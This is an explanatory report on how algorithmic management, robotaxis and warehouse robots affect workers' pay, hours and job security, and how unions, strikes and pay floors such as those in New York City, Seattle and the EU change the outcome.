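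Uber and Lyft both say they want to keep good drivers on the road, but a wrongful removal costs the platform little when many drivers are waiting for passengers, because someone else will quickly take the removed driver's trips. Leaving a dangerous driver on the app could cost it much more. An employer who has paid to recruit and train someone has a stronger reason to check before dismissing them.

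### Hours and tenure

Scheduling software can reduce a worker's income without changing the hourly wage. Suppose a warehouse needs 50 pickers on its busiest days, 30 on its quietest and 40 on average. Without good forecasts, it might schedule all 50 every day. If software can predict orders, the warehouse can guarantee shifts to 30 people and call in the other 20 only when it needs them. It then pays for a fifth fewer hours, and the 20 on call lose half their shifts.

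Short training times make layoffs cheaper too. In the earlier example, a picker costs the firm $25 an hour, or $1,000 a week, and a replacement costs $6,000. If a quiet season cuts the value of the picker's work to $500 a week, the firm loses $500 for each week it keeps the picker. Keeping the picker is still cheaper than hiring a replacement later if the quiet season lasts less than 12 weeks. If headsets let newcomers learn the job in a day and cut the replacement cost to $1,000, the firm saves money by laying the picker off whenever it expects more than two quiet weeks.

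Some evidence suggests that workers under algorithmic management feel less secure in their jobs. *Computer in Command* (Jensen, Oosterwijk and Nørgaard, 2024) surveyed union members in Denmark, Sweden, Norway and Finland, most of them in warehouses and customer service. The table compares estimates for workers who experienced none of the forms of algorithmic management in the survey with estimates for those who experienced the most, after adjusting for age, pay, education, sector and other differences.

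| Score from 0 to 1 | No algorithmic management | Most algorithmic management |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom to decide how to work | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Workload | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Stress | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| Perceived risk of losing the job within a year | 0.14 | 0.33 |

Workers rated how likely they were to lose their job by choosing one of five answers from "very unlikely" to "very likely". A score of 0.33 falls between the second-lowest answer and the middle one, and should not be read as a 33% chance of losing the job. On average, even the most closely managed workers thought they would probably keep their jobs. The table pools the four countries' results, but FEPS's *Computer in command* (2024), a summary of the project, reports a link with lower job security in Norway as well.

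Jensen and colleagues suggest two explanations. The risk may be real, because firms that match staffing to demand may offer fewer guaranteed hours. Or constant evaluation may just make people feel at risk, since many workers assessed by a computer believe that the results influence layoffs. Unpredictable orders could also explain the link, because they give a warehouse more reason both to buy scheduling software and to lay people off.

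Using AIM-WORK, the EU-wide survey of workers, Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani (2026) similarly found that people under algorithmic management had less autonomy, less ability to take breaks and more stress. These links were strongest where software directed how people did their tasks and how fast they worked. Conditions tended to be worse for workers under several kinds of algorithmic management at once, and results varied considerably between countries. In an earlier analysis, Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues (2025) found that some forms of monitoring and management had no significant link with working conditions, but that the full combination was associated with generally worse conditions.

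All these results are associations. The surveys compare different people, and firms may introduce such software mainly in jobs that were already rushed and strictly supervised. Following the same workers before and after the software arrives would be a better test. Abraham and colleagues used tax records to follow individual American taxi drivers, but they measured the effect of new competition, not of an employer putting its own staff under software.

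Monitoring software could also lead firms to replace employees with contractors. Firms employ people partly because they can watch and direct employees, and software now makes it easier to do both with outsiders. WageIndicator's *Algorithmic control shapes platform work* (2026) describes a survey of online platform workers in Europe, in which three-quarters reported constant time tracking, two-thirds said their communications were monitored, and half said their screens were. The survey shows that outsiders can be closely supervised, but it does not show that any firm has replaced employees with them, because the respondents already worked through platforms. The Joint Research Centre's *Algorithmic management and digital monitoring of work* names outsourcing as a possible effect but does not measure it.

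### Workers' movements as training data

Engineers can use the records from a picker's headset and scanner to improve routes and targets, but the records don't show how the picker's fingers got a bottle out of a crowded bin. To teach a robot to do this, developers usually need video, often from a camera on the worker's head. They estimate where the hands are in each frame and train a model to predict the next movement from what the camera sees. They then adapt the model to the robot's hands, which differ from a person's in shape and strength.

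Corrections are also useful. If a person takes over when a robot fails, the recording shows both the mistake and a way to fix it. A support agent who rewrites an AI system's suggested reply gives its developers a poor answer and a better one to the same question.

AI direction could make video more useful, because the software already has a record of what the worker is trying to do. An instruction to take a bottle of shampoo from a certain shelf can serve as a label for the next few seconds of video. Without the instruction, somebody has to watch the video and write the label.

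Most of the people making such recordings do not seem to be under AI direction. NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) describes a textile factory in Karur, India, where workers wear head cameras while they work. A woman who packs aprons for $90 a month had been told to wear one three times, and she learned what the recordings were for only when NPR's reporter told her. Elsewhere in the city, staff at a data company called Objectways film themselves using a pair of robot claws to screw lids on and off bottles. They repeat the task about 100 times so that a robot with similar claws can learn it.

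The apron packer's job may be safe for some time. NPR mentions a household robot that sells for $20,000, more than 18 years of her pay, and electricity in much of India is costly and unreliable. The head of Objectways expects robots there to cost more than people, and says Indian clients want robots mainly for jobs they cannot fill, such as tapping rubber trees. But the company also sells foreign clients data for training robots to do repetitive industrial work. Recordings made in India could therefore help replace a picker in the United States, where wages are much higher, before they help replace anyone in Karur.

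Demand for recordings is growing elsewhere. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) reports that Memories.ai, a startup founded by former Meta researchers, has launched a platform where gig workers film physical tasks, and that the company says its customers include three leading AI labs. *Sensors, head-mounted cameras, recordings* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Chinese robotics companies are also recruiting large numbers of people for this work. None of these reports describes a robot taking the job of someone who was filmed. However, a picker who refuses to wear a camera gains little protection, because developers can film someone else.

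### Drivers in cities with robotaxis

Ride-hailing drivers already work under software that assigns their trips, and in some cities software can now drive the car too. The robotaxi company Waymo completed about 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September 2026, or 51,000 a day (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). That is work for about 3,200 full-time drivers, assuming each would complete 16 trips a day and the passengers would otherwise have taken a car with a driver.

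Robotaxis have had a small average effect on drivers so far. Gridwise (2026), a company that tracks drivers' earnings, found that trips per hour fell by 5.3% in five robotaxi cities (Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco) in the year to the end of 2025, and by 2.6% nationwide. If robotaxis caused the whole difference, a driver making $20 an hour would lose about 55 cents of that.

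Results vary between cities. *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026) reports that drivers in Los Angeles have worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived. In Austin, some experienced drivers told The Rideshare Guy (*New Data Shows AVs Are Cutting Into Rideshare Driver Pay*) that their income had fallen by 30 to 40% in a year, although Gridwise's data showed only a small decline. Full-time drivers in the areas Waymo serves could lose far more than average, but the drivers with the worst losses may also have been the most willing to talk.

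In San Francisco, by contrast, drivers earned 16% more per quarter in Gridwise's data, which run to mid-2026. Passengers paid the same, but the platforms' fees fell by 47%. If a platform used to keep $5 of a $20 fare, after a 47% cut it keeps $2.65 and the driver gets $17.35 instead of $15, a rise of almost 16%. Lower fees could explain the whole increase, though drivers who stayed may also have gained trips from others who quit. Fee cuts can't keep protecting drivers' earnings for long, because the platform in this example has only $2.65 left to give up.

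Robotaxis create some jobs. Landymore (2026), in *Former Lyft Drivers Now Doing Menial Tasks for Their Waymo Overlords*, reports that former Lyft drivers now clean and service Waymo's cars. But one cleaner can presumably look after many cars in a shift, so the number of cleaners a fleet needs will be far smaller than the number of drivers it replaces.

Most drivers do not yet compete with robotaxis. The worldwide fleet more than doubled during 2025 but reached only about 8,000 vehicles in roughly 20 cities, according to *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (Salvador, 2026).

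### People in automated warehouses

Amazon offers the best current evidence that directed workers can keep their jobs alongside machines. It has more than a million warehouse robots and, according to its 2025 annual report, still employed over 1.5 million people across the whole company, including its offices (IT之家, *亚马逊“机器人员工”数量突破100万台，人类员工数量超150万人*, 2026).

At an Amazon warehouse in Tracy, California, hundreds of robots carry goods, sort packages and move carts. *Robotar dominerar på Amazons lagergolv* (Stenlund, 2026) reports that the robots have not made the staff redundant, and that people now do more monitoring, maintenance and troubleshooting. A senior manager there answered "Who knows?" when asked whether robots could eventually replace warehouse jobs, including his own (IBTimes UK, *'Who Knows?'*, 2026).

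Automation can also stall. In October 2025 Amazon announced Blue Jay, a system that coordinates several robotic arms. By February 2026 the company had stopped using it in its operations but kept the underlying technology, according to an update to *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025).

Automation may leave a job in place but make it harder to keep doing. IT之家 cites a 2025 study that found 40% fewer severe injuries in Amazon's robotic warehouses than in its traditional ones, but 77% more minor injuries linked to repetitive movements. In Reddit posts, workers described the robotic warehouses as easier on the body but more mentally tiring, because of the repetition and faster pace.

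Growing orders can keep people in work for years. If AI direction raises output per hour by 15% once and orders grow by 5% a year, total hours return to their old level in about three years. But if robots and better software keep cutting the hours each order takes by 10% a year, orders have to grow by 11% a year to keep hours steady. Amazon's growth may also have eliminated jobs at shops and rival warehouses that lost customers to it.

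A company can employ the same number of people from year to year while replacing many of them. A warehouse with 1,000 pickers both this year and next may have replaced half of them in between.

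## Whether organised workers change the outcome

Workers who organise can try to stop a firm from adopting AI direction, change how it uses the software, or claim more of the gain. They seem to have little effect on adoption. They have had more success limiting how employers use the software to punish people, and a few unions have also won raises. Their power over pay depends mostly on whether they can halt the work. AI direction makes a strike more damaging but also lets firms replace strikers more quickly.

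### Representation and the adoption of monitoring

European workplaces with worker representatives are slightly more likely to use monitoring software, which suggests that unions don't keep it out. Belloc and colleagues used a 2019 survey of more than 21,000 workplaces with at least ten employees. About a quarter had a trade union, a works council (an elected body of employees with legal rights to be informed, consulted or asked for consent) or something similar. About 27% used data analytics to monitor employees' performance. After adjusting for country, industry, size and other differences, workplaces with representatives were 3.6 percentage points more likely to monitor performance this way.

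Good management might explain why some firms have both worker representation and digital monitoring, so Belloc and colleagues also compared workplaces on either side of legal size thresholds. In many EU countries, workers gain the right to a representative body, or a stronger version of that right, once a workplace or firm has a certain number of employees. Workplaces just above and just below the threshold should otherwise be alike. Among workplaces within four employees of the threshold, representation was 4.6 percentage points more common above it, and so was digital monitoring.

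The equal figures are suspicious because, if the threshold affects monitoring only through representation, every workplace that gained representatives because of the threshold must also have started monitoring because of them. That is hard to believe, so chance or some other difference probably explains part of the result. The effect on monitoring was also statistically uncertain in samples limited to single-site firms or to workplaces even closer to the threshold. The study is fairly good evidence that representation does not greatly reduce monitoring, and weaker evidence that it increases monitoring.

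In Belloc and colleagues' model, a firm with a works council can have more reason to buy monitoring software than a firm without one. Representatives make monitoring more expensive to introduce, because the firm has to negotiate, and less useful for discipline and planning, because they restrict what managers can do with the data. But workers who trust those restrictions resent the monitoring less and put in more effort. Pickers might accept a record of every step they take, for example, if supervisors could use it to shorten routes but not to dismiss anyone. If the gain in trust is large enough, the benefit to the firm outweighs both drawbacks.

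Another possibility is that employers who face a combative workforce buy monitoring software to regain control. Belloc and colleagues adjusted for recent strikes and for managers' complaints about the workplace climate, and the link remained. They also cite a German study by Genz and others, which found that works councils reduced the use of digital technologies in general but increased it in plants where many people did physically demanding work.

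### Changing how firms use the software

*Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* (Milanez, 2025) reports an experiment for the OECD that tested whether consultation can improve a system before a firm installs it. The experiment involved three German manufacturers and a simulated algorithmic management system, which could be altered in ways that affected productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and works council representatives agreed on a design that they judged would preserve the firm's productivity gains and make the jobs better.

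This was the participants' own judgement, and an employer risks little by compromising in a simulation. Three firms in a country with strong works councils are also a small and favourable sample, and Milanez calls for larger tests in other sectors and countries. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, cite the experiment as showing that consultation preserved productivity while improving jobs, but that claim is stronger than the evidence supports. They argue more convincingly that workers gain no real influence if they hear about a system shortly before it is installed. By then the firm has paid for the software and connected it to its stock records, so every change costs more.

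Riso and colleagues describe an OECD survey of finance and manufacturing firms in which fewer than half had consulted workers about AI. Of those that had, 60 to 65% reported a result such as new guidelines or a collective agreement. They were also more likely than other firms to report that AI had improved performance and working conditions, though they may be better employers in other ways. According to Riso and colleagues, consultation is often weak or absent in retail, transport and warehousing, where software directs many workers.

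Strong works councils can change the system itself. *Algorithmic Management*, a research overview, cites case studies by Krzywdzinski and others in which a works council gave workers significant influence over the system. In the Nordic survey by Jensen and colleagues, algorithmic management did less damage to trust, autonomy and motivation where workers had more say.

Differences between countries support the same conclusion. *Job quality and the platformisation of regular work* (2026), a Joint Research Centre working paper based on the EU-wide AIM-WORK survey, linked some forms of monitoring and algorithmic management to lower autonomy and more intense work, but almost only in central and eastern member states. In western countries, job quality was generally no worse for workers under such systems. The paper argues that labour market institutions prevent the harm there.

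That is plausible, but such institutions include labour inspectors, minimum wages and dismissal law as well as unions. The systems may also be harsher in the east. According to Social Europe's *The Algorithmic Workplace*, digital monitoring, including its most intrusive forms, is most common in some central and eastern states. Weak unions or the mix of industries could explain this. The working paper found that people in routine manual jobs faced closer monitoring than those in intellectual jobs, so a country with more assembly lines could have worse results even with identical institutions. Comparing similar plants that one company runs with the same software in Germany and Poland would help separate these explanations.

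### What strikes and agreements have won

Warehouse workers at Woolworths, an Australian supermarket chain, went on strike over what the company called the Framework, a system much like the picker's headset. Information Age's *Woolies workers claim victory over AI surveillance* reports the union's account of how it worked. Software calculated a standard time for each task and set a pick rate, and workers faced discipline if they did not always meet it. Headsets assigned the tasks and monitored productivity.

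More than 1,500 workers went on strike for 17 days in late 2024, according to The New Daily (2024). The agreement that ended the strike also ended automatic punishment based on measured speed, and raised pay by more than inflation. OHS Reps' *Woolworths & Lineage Warehouse Workers Save Christmas*, a union-side account, adds that Woolworths agreed not to discipline people for failing to work at 100% speed at all times. The World Socialist Web Site (2024), which is hostile to both the company and the union's leaders, called the changes "minor tweaks" because the Framework itself stayed in place. It put the raise at around 4%, based on workers' comments on social media.

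Both sides say Woolworths can still time its pickers, but a slow score no longer leads automatically to a penalty. If slow workers are harder to dismiss, the company still has some reason to pay an efficiency wage.

Workers who took part in the strike lost 17 days' pay, or 4.7% of a year's pay. If the strike raised wages by one percentage point more than Woolworths would otherwise have paid, they would need almost five years to earn that back. For many of them, the limit on discipline may have been worth more than the money.

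Dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts won far more. After a three-day strike in October 2024, they got a contract that raises pay by 62% over six years and keeps a ban on fully automated equipment. Hollywood writers, who struck for 148 days in 2023, won a rule that bars studios from requiring them to use AI. The writers' case is less relevant to the picker, because they sell judgement rather than physical work.

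Ride-hailing drivers in Massachusetts had not won a first contract by November 2026, so their union's effect on pay is unknown. The App Drivers Union won certification in May (Fong, *Two Paths for Rideshare Organizing*, 2026). It began talks with Uber and Lyft in August, and its leaders say the companies are moving too slowly (Adame, *Massachusetts rideshare drivers rally for fair contract, higher wages*, 2026). The drivers and companies are "at odds" over how to handle deactivations (Solis, *Rideshare drivers plan rally amid Uber, Lyft contract talks*, 2026). Thousands of drivers rallied in November (CBS News, *Massachusetts Uber and Lyft drivers demand better pay, protections*, 2026).

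Few agreements cover AI. Riso and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 148 trade union representatives in Europe, of whom about 20% said their agreements contained AI provisions. In France, fewer than one in a thousand company agreements signed between 2017 and 2024 mentioned AI (around 240 of nearly 285,000). Many of those agreements predate the current AI systems, so the share has probably risen since.

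Worker representation does not by itself raise pay. Works councils often have no power to bargain over wages. In much of Europe, unions do that for a whole industry. The studies that Belloc and colleagues cite find that giving workers a formal say in company decisions has little or no effect on wages.

### When workers have bargaining power

AI direction can make a strike more damaging, because plans are useless without workers to carry them out. Under the earlier scarcity formula, in which output depends on cognitive and physical work together, if half of all physical workers stop, output falls by a third when the two kinds of work were equally plentiful before the strike. It falls by 48% if AI had already made cognitive work ten times as plentiful.

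The same software makes strikers easier to replace. If new pickers need six weeks to learn a building, a warehouse that hires replacements will run badly for most of that time. The warehouse only has to find enough people if they can learn the job from a headset in a day. Finding them can still be difficult, so an employer that needs 1,500 pickers just before Christmas, in a city with plenty of other jobs, may prefer to settle.

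Easy replacement also makes a union more valuable to its members. In the earlier wage example, competition from newcomers cut the picker's bargaining share from a half to a quarter and left the wage at $23.50. Pickers have more bargaining power as a group because together they can close the warehouse, while one picker's threat to quit has little effect. If a union bargained for everyone and restored the share to a half, the wage would be $29.

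To act together, workers have to know one another and have an employer to bargain with. Fong describes how companies use subcontracting and franchising to avoid an employer's responsibility for workers. More than a million people work in McDonald's restaurants in the United States, of which there are over 13,700, but the company accepts that responsibility for only 105,000 of those workers. Platforms do something similar by treating drivers as contractors. A person hired by an AI agent for one errand has no colleagues to organise with.

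Bargaining with a whole industry at once can solve part of this problem. If Uber alone agreed to pay drivers more, it might have to raise fares and could then lose passengers to Lyft. A contract that covered both companies would remove that risk, although it would not stop robotaxis from undercutting them.

### Resistance without a union

Couriers and drivers who have no union often resist by outwitting the software. *Algorithmic management and worker agency* (Dasgupta, Carbery and colleagues, 2026), one of the few studies to ask managers about this, draws on 37 interviews with 17 current and former managers from ten food and grocery delivery platforms. The managers described couriers who declined orders in the hope that the fee would rise, faked their location, or ran several accounts to get more work. Some couriers worked with restaurants to place fake orders, and others marked meals as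 delivered without handing them over.

Companies noticed these tricks slowly, often by chance, and then changed the software. One platform capped the fee for an order at £45 to stop couriers pushing it up without limit. It also asked couriers for a two-digit code from the customer, which cut the share of orders falsely marked as delivered from about 2% to about 0.2%, and added facial recognition to check who was using each account. A manager at another platform described warnings that led to temporary and then permanent blocks. Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that couriers expose gaps that the platforms then close, and so unwittingly help to build the system that controls them.

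The interviews support the claim that resistance prompts tighter controls. They are weaker evidence that resistance leaves couriers worse off, because the study did not measure pay or compare platforms with more and less resistance. Couriers who found a trick earned more until the company noticed, and a £45 ceiling is still high enough to let them hold out for a better fee on an ordinary order. Some of the fixes also protect other couriers, because a person who fakes a location to get orders takes them from someone who is really outside the restaurant.

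Coordinated log-offs, in which many couriers leave the app at once, are harder for a platform to counter with new rules, but they may cost it little. One manager put the loss from a strike before Valentine's Day at "13k" and called that "peanuts". When too few couriers are available, the software can remove restaurants from the app, so customers see a shorter list instead of waiting for a late meal. The same company stopped updating its software during strikes, in case it crashed and the strikers got the credit.

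Managers worried more about reputation, especially among investors. One said that no automated system could fix a collective decision to stop work, and that the company was open to talks with unions. A log-off may therefore achieve more by getting a company to negotiate than by reducing its orders.

Not all workers can use these tactics. *How Platform Workers Contest Algorithmic Management* criticises earlier research for assuming that they can, when workers' motives and resources differ. A courier who depends on one app for rent has more to lose from being blocked than a student who uses three. Riso and colleagues add that employees in ordinary workplaces are less able to use such tactics because managers can see them more easily.

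### Whether higher pay brings robots sooner

A union that wins higher pay also gives the employer more reason to automate. In the cheapest case described earlier, a Digit robot working at half a person's speed costs $25.80 to do what an undirected person does in an hour. A directed picker gets a third more done, so the robot would cost $34.40 to match an hour of the picker's work. Software and turnover add $2.50 an hour to the cost of the picker, so the robot would become cheaper once wages, payroll taxes and benefits passed $31.90 an hour.

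The $23.50 wage exceeds that limit only if taxes and benefits add more than about 36%, but the union's $29 wage exceeds it if they add more than 10%. The raise could therefore make robots worth buying in a busy warehouse, for the few jobs that a Digit can do. In a warehouse with a single shift, the robot would cost about $80 for the same work, and no likely raise would make it worth buying.

There is some evidence that strong labour institutions speed up automation. Belloc and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Presidente, which found this effect particularly in industries where firms invest heavily in plants they cannot easily resell. Once such a plant exists, workers can demand more by threatening to stop it, which gives the owner a reason to automate. Other research they cite is more encouraging for workers. Two German studies found that people exposed to automation received extra training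 and moved to more skilled tasks within the same firm. Earlier work by Belloc and co-authors linked worker representation to more advanced technology, but also to job designs that were harder to automate.

Higher pay can leave workers better off even if it shortens the job. A picker who could earn $18 an hour elsewhere gains an extra $5.50 an hour at the lower wage and $11 at the union wage. The union wage is therefore better for the picker unless it cuts the remaining life of the job by more than half. This assumes that a dismissed picker can still get the $18 job, which is less certain if the supermarket brings in robots at the same time.

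## Whether regulation changes the outcome

Governments can set minimum pay, restrict what software may decide about workers, or make someone legally responsible as the workers' employer. So far, only the effects of minimum pay have been measured. App couriers' hourly earnings more than doubled after New York City introduced a minimum, while Seattle's minimum seems to have left the busiest drivers' monthly earnings unchanged. Rules on automated decisions are mostly too new to evaluate, and few protect ordinary employees such as warehouse pickers.

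### When a floor costs jobs

The four people in the earlier monopsony example would accept $12, $15, $18 and $21 an hour, and each produces $25 an hour. An employer that pays everyone the same makes the most profit by offering $18 and hiring three. Under a legal minimum of $21, the firm would make a profit of $12 an hour with three workers and $16 with four, so it hires all four. Pay and employment both rise, and the firm's profit falls from $21 to $16 an hour.

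In a competitive market, rival firms would already have bid pay up to $25, so a $21 minimum would change nothing. A $26 minimum would eliminate all four jobs, with or without monopsony power. A minimum wage therefore avoids job losses only while it stays below the value of what workers produce.

A pay floor also limits personalised pay. If software offers each person the least they would accept, an $18 minimum raises the two lowest of the four offers to $18 and leaves the other two unchanged. All four people keep their jobs, and the firm pays them $9 an hour more in total.

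### Paying for waiting time

In these examples, the firm pays for every hour. But platforms often pay only for active time, from when a courier accepts an order until the customer receives it. Suppose customers order 100 deliveries an hour and each takes half an hour. The table compares a floor of $30 per active hour with a floor of $20 for every hour online.

| Couriers online | Active-time floor: platform pays in total | Each courier gets per hour | All-time floor: platform pays in total | Each courier gets per hour |
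|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | $1,500 | $25 | $1,200 | $20 |
| 100 | $1,500 | $15 | $2,000 | $20 |
| 150 | $1,500 | $10 | $3,000 | $20 |

Extra couriers cost the platform nothing under the active-time floor, and they lower one another's pay. The all-time floor gives the platform a reason to keep people off the app, because each extra courier costs it $20 an hour.

California guarantees ride-hailing and delivery workers 120% of the local minimum wage, but only for active time, which starts once the app has sent the worker a job. Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and Instacart sponsored the 2020 referendum that created this guarantee. A worker-led study, cited in Dubal and Negrón's brief for the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, found that Uber and Lyft drivers in California made $6.20 an hour after the law passed. Seattle's minimum also covers only active time. New York's plan was the first in the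 country for an hourly wage covering all working time, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *New York City’s app-based delivery workers will receive a long-overdue pay raise*.

### New York's couriers

New York City began enforcing minimum pay of $17.96 an hour before tips on 4 December 2023. The rate was due to reach $22.13 by April 2026, according to the city's *Major Victory for NYC Delivery Workers*. *Restaurant Delivery App Data*, from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, summarises the monthly data that the apps must send the city. The totals below are weekly averages.

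| | October to December 2023 | October to December 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay per hour online | $7.43 | $19.78 | +166% |
| Tips per hour online | $4.69 | $2.50 | −47% |
| Hours spent on trips | 861,000 | 888,000 | +3% |
| Hours spent waiting | 1,017,000 | 186,000 | −82% |
| Deliveries | 2.67 million | 2.72 million | +2% |
| All couriers' earnings, with tips | $22.8 million | $23.9 million | +5% |

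Hourly earnings rose by 84%, but couriers as a group earned only 5% more. Nearly all of the hourly gain in this comparison came from less waiting. The city counts an hour logged into two apps as two hours, so some of the drop in waiting probably reflects couriers giving up a second app. The pay floor already applied in the last few weeks of 2023, which makes the rise in pay look smaller than it was.

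Lower tips offset much of the gain. In the week enforcement began, Uber Eats and DoorDash stopped offering New York customers a tip option at checkout, and the average tip on their apps dropped from $3.66 to $0.93. Tips held steady on rival apps that kept their screens unchanged. The department's *Uber Eats and DoorDash Engineered a $550 Million Pay Cut* estimates that by June 2025 the companies had paid couriers $1.2 billion more than before, while tips had fallen by $554 million, or about 46% of the extra pay.

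A law in force since 26 January 2026 makes the apps offer a tip option before or during checkout. The city found that average tips rose from $1.18 per delivery in the four weeks before that date to $2.29 in the four weeks after. By July, couriers were earning $27.32 an hour, up from $10.48 in December 2023, according to the department's *Delivery apps tried to take away workers’ tips* (2026). Customers were placing 3.3 million orders a week, 700,000 more than when enforcement began. The pay floor clearly did not stop the business from growing, but with no comparison city, we cannot tell from these figures whether it would have grown faster without the floor.

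Some people lost access to the work. *From Pickup Game to Starting Lineup* (Harger, 2026), a paper for a tech industry group, reports that platforms began to cap how many couriers could be active at once. At one point, Uber Eats said it had more than 27,000 people on its New York waiting list. The number of couriers making deliveries fell by 23% between the two periods in the table, although that count includes some people twice.

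James Parrott, an economist who advised the city on the rule, thinks it worked because of this same limit. In the Center for New York City Affairs' *How New York Improved Worker Earnings*, he puts the number of couriers making deliveries at 76,000 just before the pay floor took effect and 70,000 at the end of 2025. Harger and Parrott largely agree about what happened but disagree about how much the lost access matters. Hourly averages can't settle that disagreement because they leave out everyone on the waiting list.

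An earlier New York pay floor for ride-hailing drivers had a smaller effect. Koustas, Parrott and Reich (2020) found in *New York City’s Gig Driver Pay Standard* that it raised driver pay by about 9% in its first year, and that fares rose only slightly more than in Chicago, which had no such rule.

### Seattle's drivers

Seattle's pay floor, which took effect in January 2024, required at least 44 cents a minute plus 74 cents a mile for active time, or $5 per order if that was more. *Delivering Higher Pay?* (An, Garin and Kovak, 2025) used records from the earnings tracker Gridwise to compare drivers who had mostly worked in Seattle with drivers elsewhere in Washington State. This comparison is better evidence of cause and effect than New York's figures, because other changes in the delivery business should have affected both groups.

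Among the busier drivers, total pay per delivery rose by about a third, from $10.37 to $13.93, even though tips fell by $1.51. But these drivers made about a quarter fewer deliveries, and after the first month their monthly earnings were no higher than they would have been without the rule.

An and colleagues found no clear fall in drivers' working hours, although their estimates are imprecise. On the apps with detailed records, drivers waited about five minutes longer between orders and drove farther to reach them. Drivers who made only a few deliveries a month may have gained a little, but the estimate is too uncertain to tell.

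Within three months, newcomers were making most of Seattle's deliveries in the data, while elsewhere in the state established drivers still made twice as many deliveries as newcomers. Higher pay per order had attracted more drivers, and the total number of orders had fallen. In An and colleagues' explanatory model, minimum pay per delivery raises drivers' earnings only if newcomers cannot join freely and orders fall by a smaller percentage than pay per order rises.

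The city's own figures look more favourable. The Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *Seattle’s App-Based Worker Minimum Payment Ordinance (SMC 8.37), the First Report* (2026) covers every driver on the five largest platforms from January 2024 to June 2025. Drivers made $30.12 per active hour after mileage costs. Per hour online, they made $15.98 after all expenses, or $19.98 with tips. The city cites an outside estimate that pay for time online was as low as $3.17 an hour before the rule.

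That estimate comes from a separate study with different data, so the gap does not measure the rule's effect. According to GeekWire, the city objects that earlier analyses relied on incomplete or self-selected data. Drivers who install an earnings tracker may well be unusually active, but the comparison drivers used the same tracker, so self-selection alone wouldn't explain why the Seattle group did no better.

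KUOW's *Seattle says gig workers are earning more since 2022 minimum pay law* reports that DoorDash blames the law for nearly a million fewer orders. The city found that orders dropped in the first weeks, then grew by 3.2% between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2025. Its data start after the law took effect, so they cannot show whether orders returned to their old level.

An and colleagues studied only the first six months. They suggest the apps may have removed tipping at checkout partly to turn drivers against the rule, in which case tips could recover if the companies came to accept it as permanent. The city's figures show that pay for time online rose 4.2% after inflation over the following year.

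### What pay floors cost

Customers paid part of the cost. In New York, the average delivery fee rose from $5.54 to $7.55 between late 2023 and late 2024, but tips fell, so the full price of an order rose only 3%, to $40.15. In Seattle, several apps added a fee of about $5 per order, which probably drove some customers away. In *Regulating Ride-Sourcing Markets*, Ghasemi, de Ruijter and colleagues (2025) simulated a pay floor for ride-hailing and found that it could raise fares and threaten platforms' survival. New York's delivery apps are in no obvious danger, since Parrott calculates that they net $5.50 per order, almost as much as before.

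Some economists think platforms can solve the problem themselves. *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies* (2026) found that an earnings floor Lyft introduced voluntarily benefited drivers without any loss to the company or its passengers, and suggests that such floors could replace legal ones. However, a company can withdraw a voluntary floor when it stops being profitable, which is when drivers would most need it.

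Delivery work cannot move far to avoid a local pay floor, because restaurant meals have to come from somewhere near the customer. In Seattle, established drivers did shift some of their work to the surrounding area, where the city's pay floor did not apply. Online work such as data labelling can move to another country, so a city's pay floor would do little to protect those workers.

A wage floor can also make robots more attractive to employers. In the earlier example, a Digit robot in a busy warehouse became cheaper than a directed picker once the picker's wages, payroll taxes and benefits passed $31.90 an hour. If the warehouse had to pay New York's courier rate of $22.13, the picker would cost that much only if taxes and benefits added 44% to the wage. A floor at that level would therefore do little to speed up automation at today's robot prices, but it would have more effect as robots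 improve. The New York and Seattle studies did not measure automation.

### The EU's rules for platforms

The EU's Platform Work Directive tries to change both how platforms treat workers and who counts as an employee. A platform that controls someone's work must treat that person as an employee unless it can prove otherwise. About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, and the European Commission estimates that platforms wrongly classify one in five of them as self-employed (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). Employee status gives these workers a right to the minimum wage where one exists, which could affect their pay more than the directive's rules on software.

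Platforms must tell workers how automated systems monitor and evaluate them, and only a human may suspend or dismiss a worker. Platforms must also consult workers' representatives before changing the software, and may not process data about workers' emotional or psychological state.

Most of these workers cannot use the new rights yet, because each country must first write them into its own law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline of 2 December 2026 (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met parts of the directive, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status. Simet and Bacciarelli of Human Rights Watch reported the day before the deadline that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. Unions also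 warn that some governments plan to weaken existing labour laws (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*).

The EU's Court of Justice can fine countries that are late in putting EU directives into national law. In 2025 it fined Germany €34 million for delays to a law protecting whistleblowers.

It is too early to measure the directive's effects, but older laws give workers some protection. In August 2026, Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for dismissing drivers through automated systems. In 2020, a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's software had unlawfully reduced couriers' access to shifts after they missed work, even if they had been ill or on strike.

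The harm in the Bologna case is easy to miss because a platform can send someone less work without suspending their account. The directive lets workers ask for human review of significant decisions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). But Wang (2026), in *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work*, asks whether freelancers who slip down a search ranking will see the decision clearly enough to challenge it. A driver who gets fewer trips may have been ranked lower, or there may just be more drivers.

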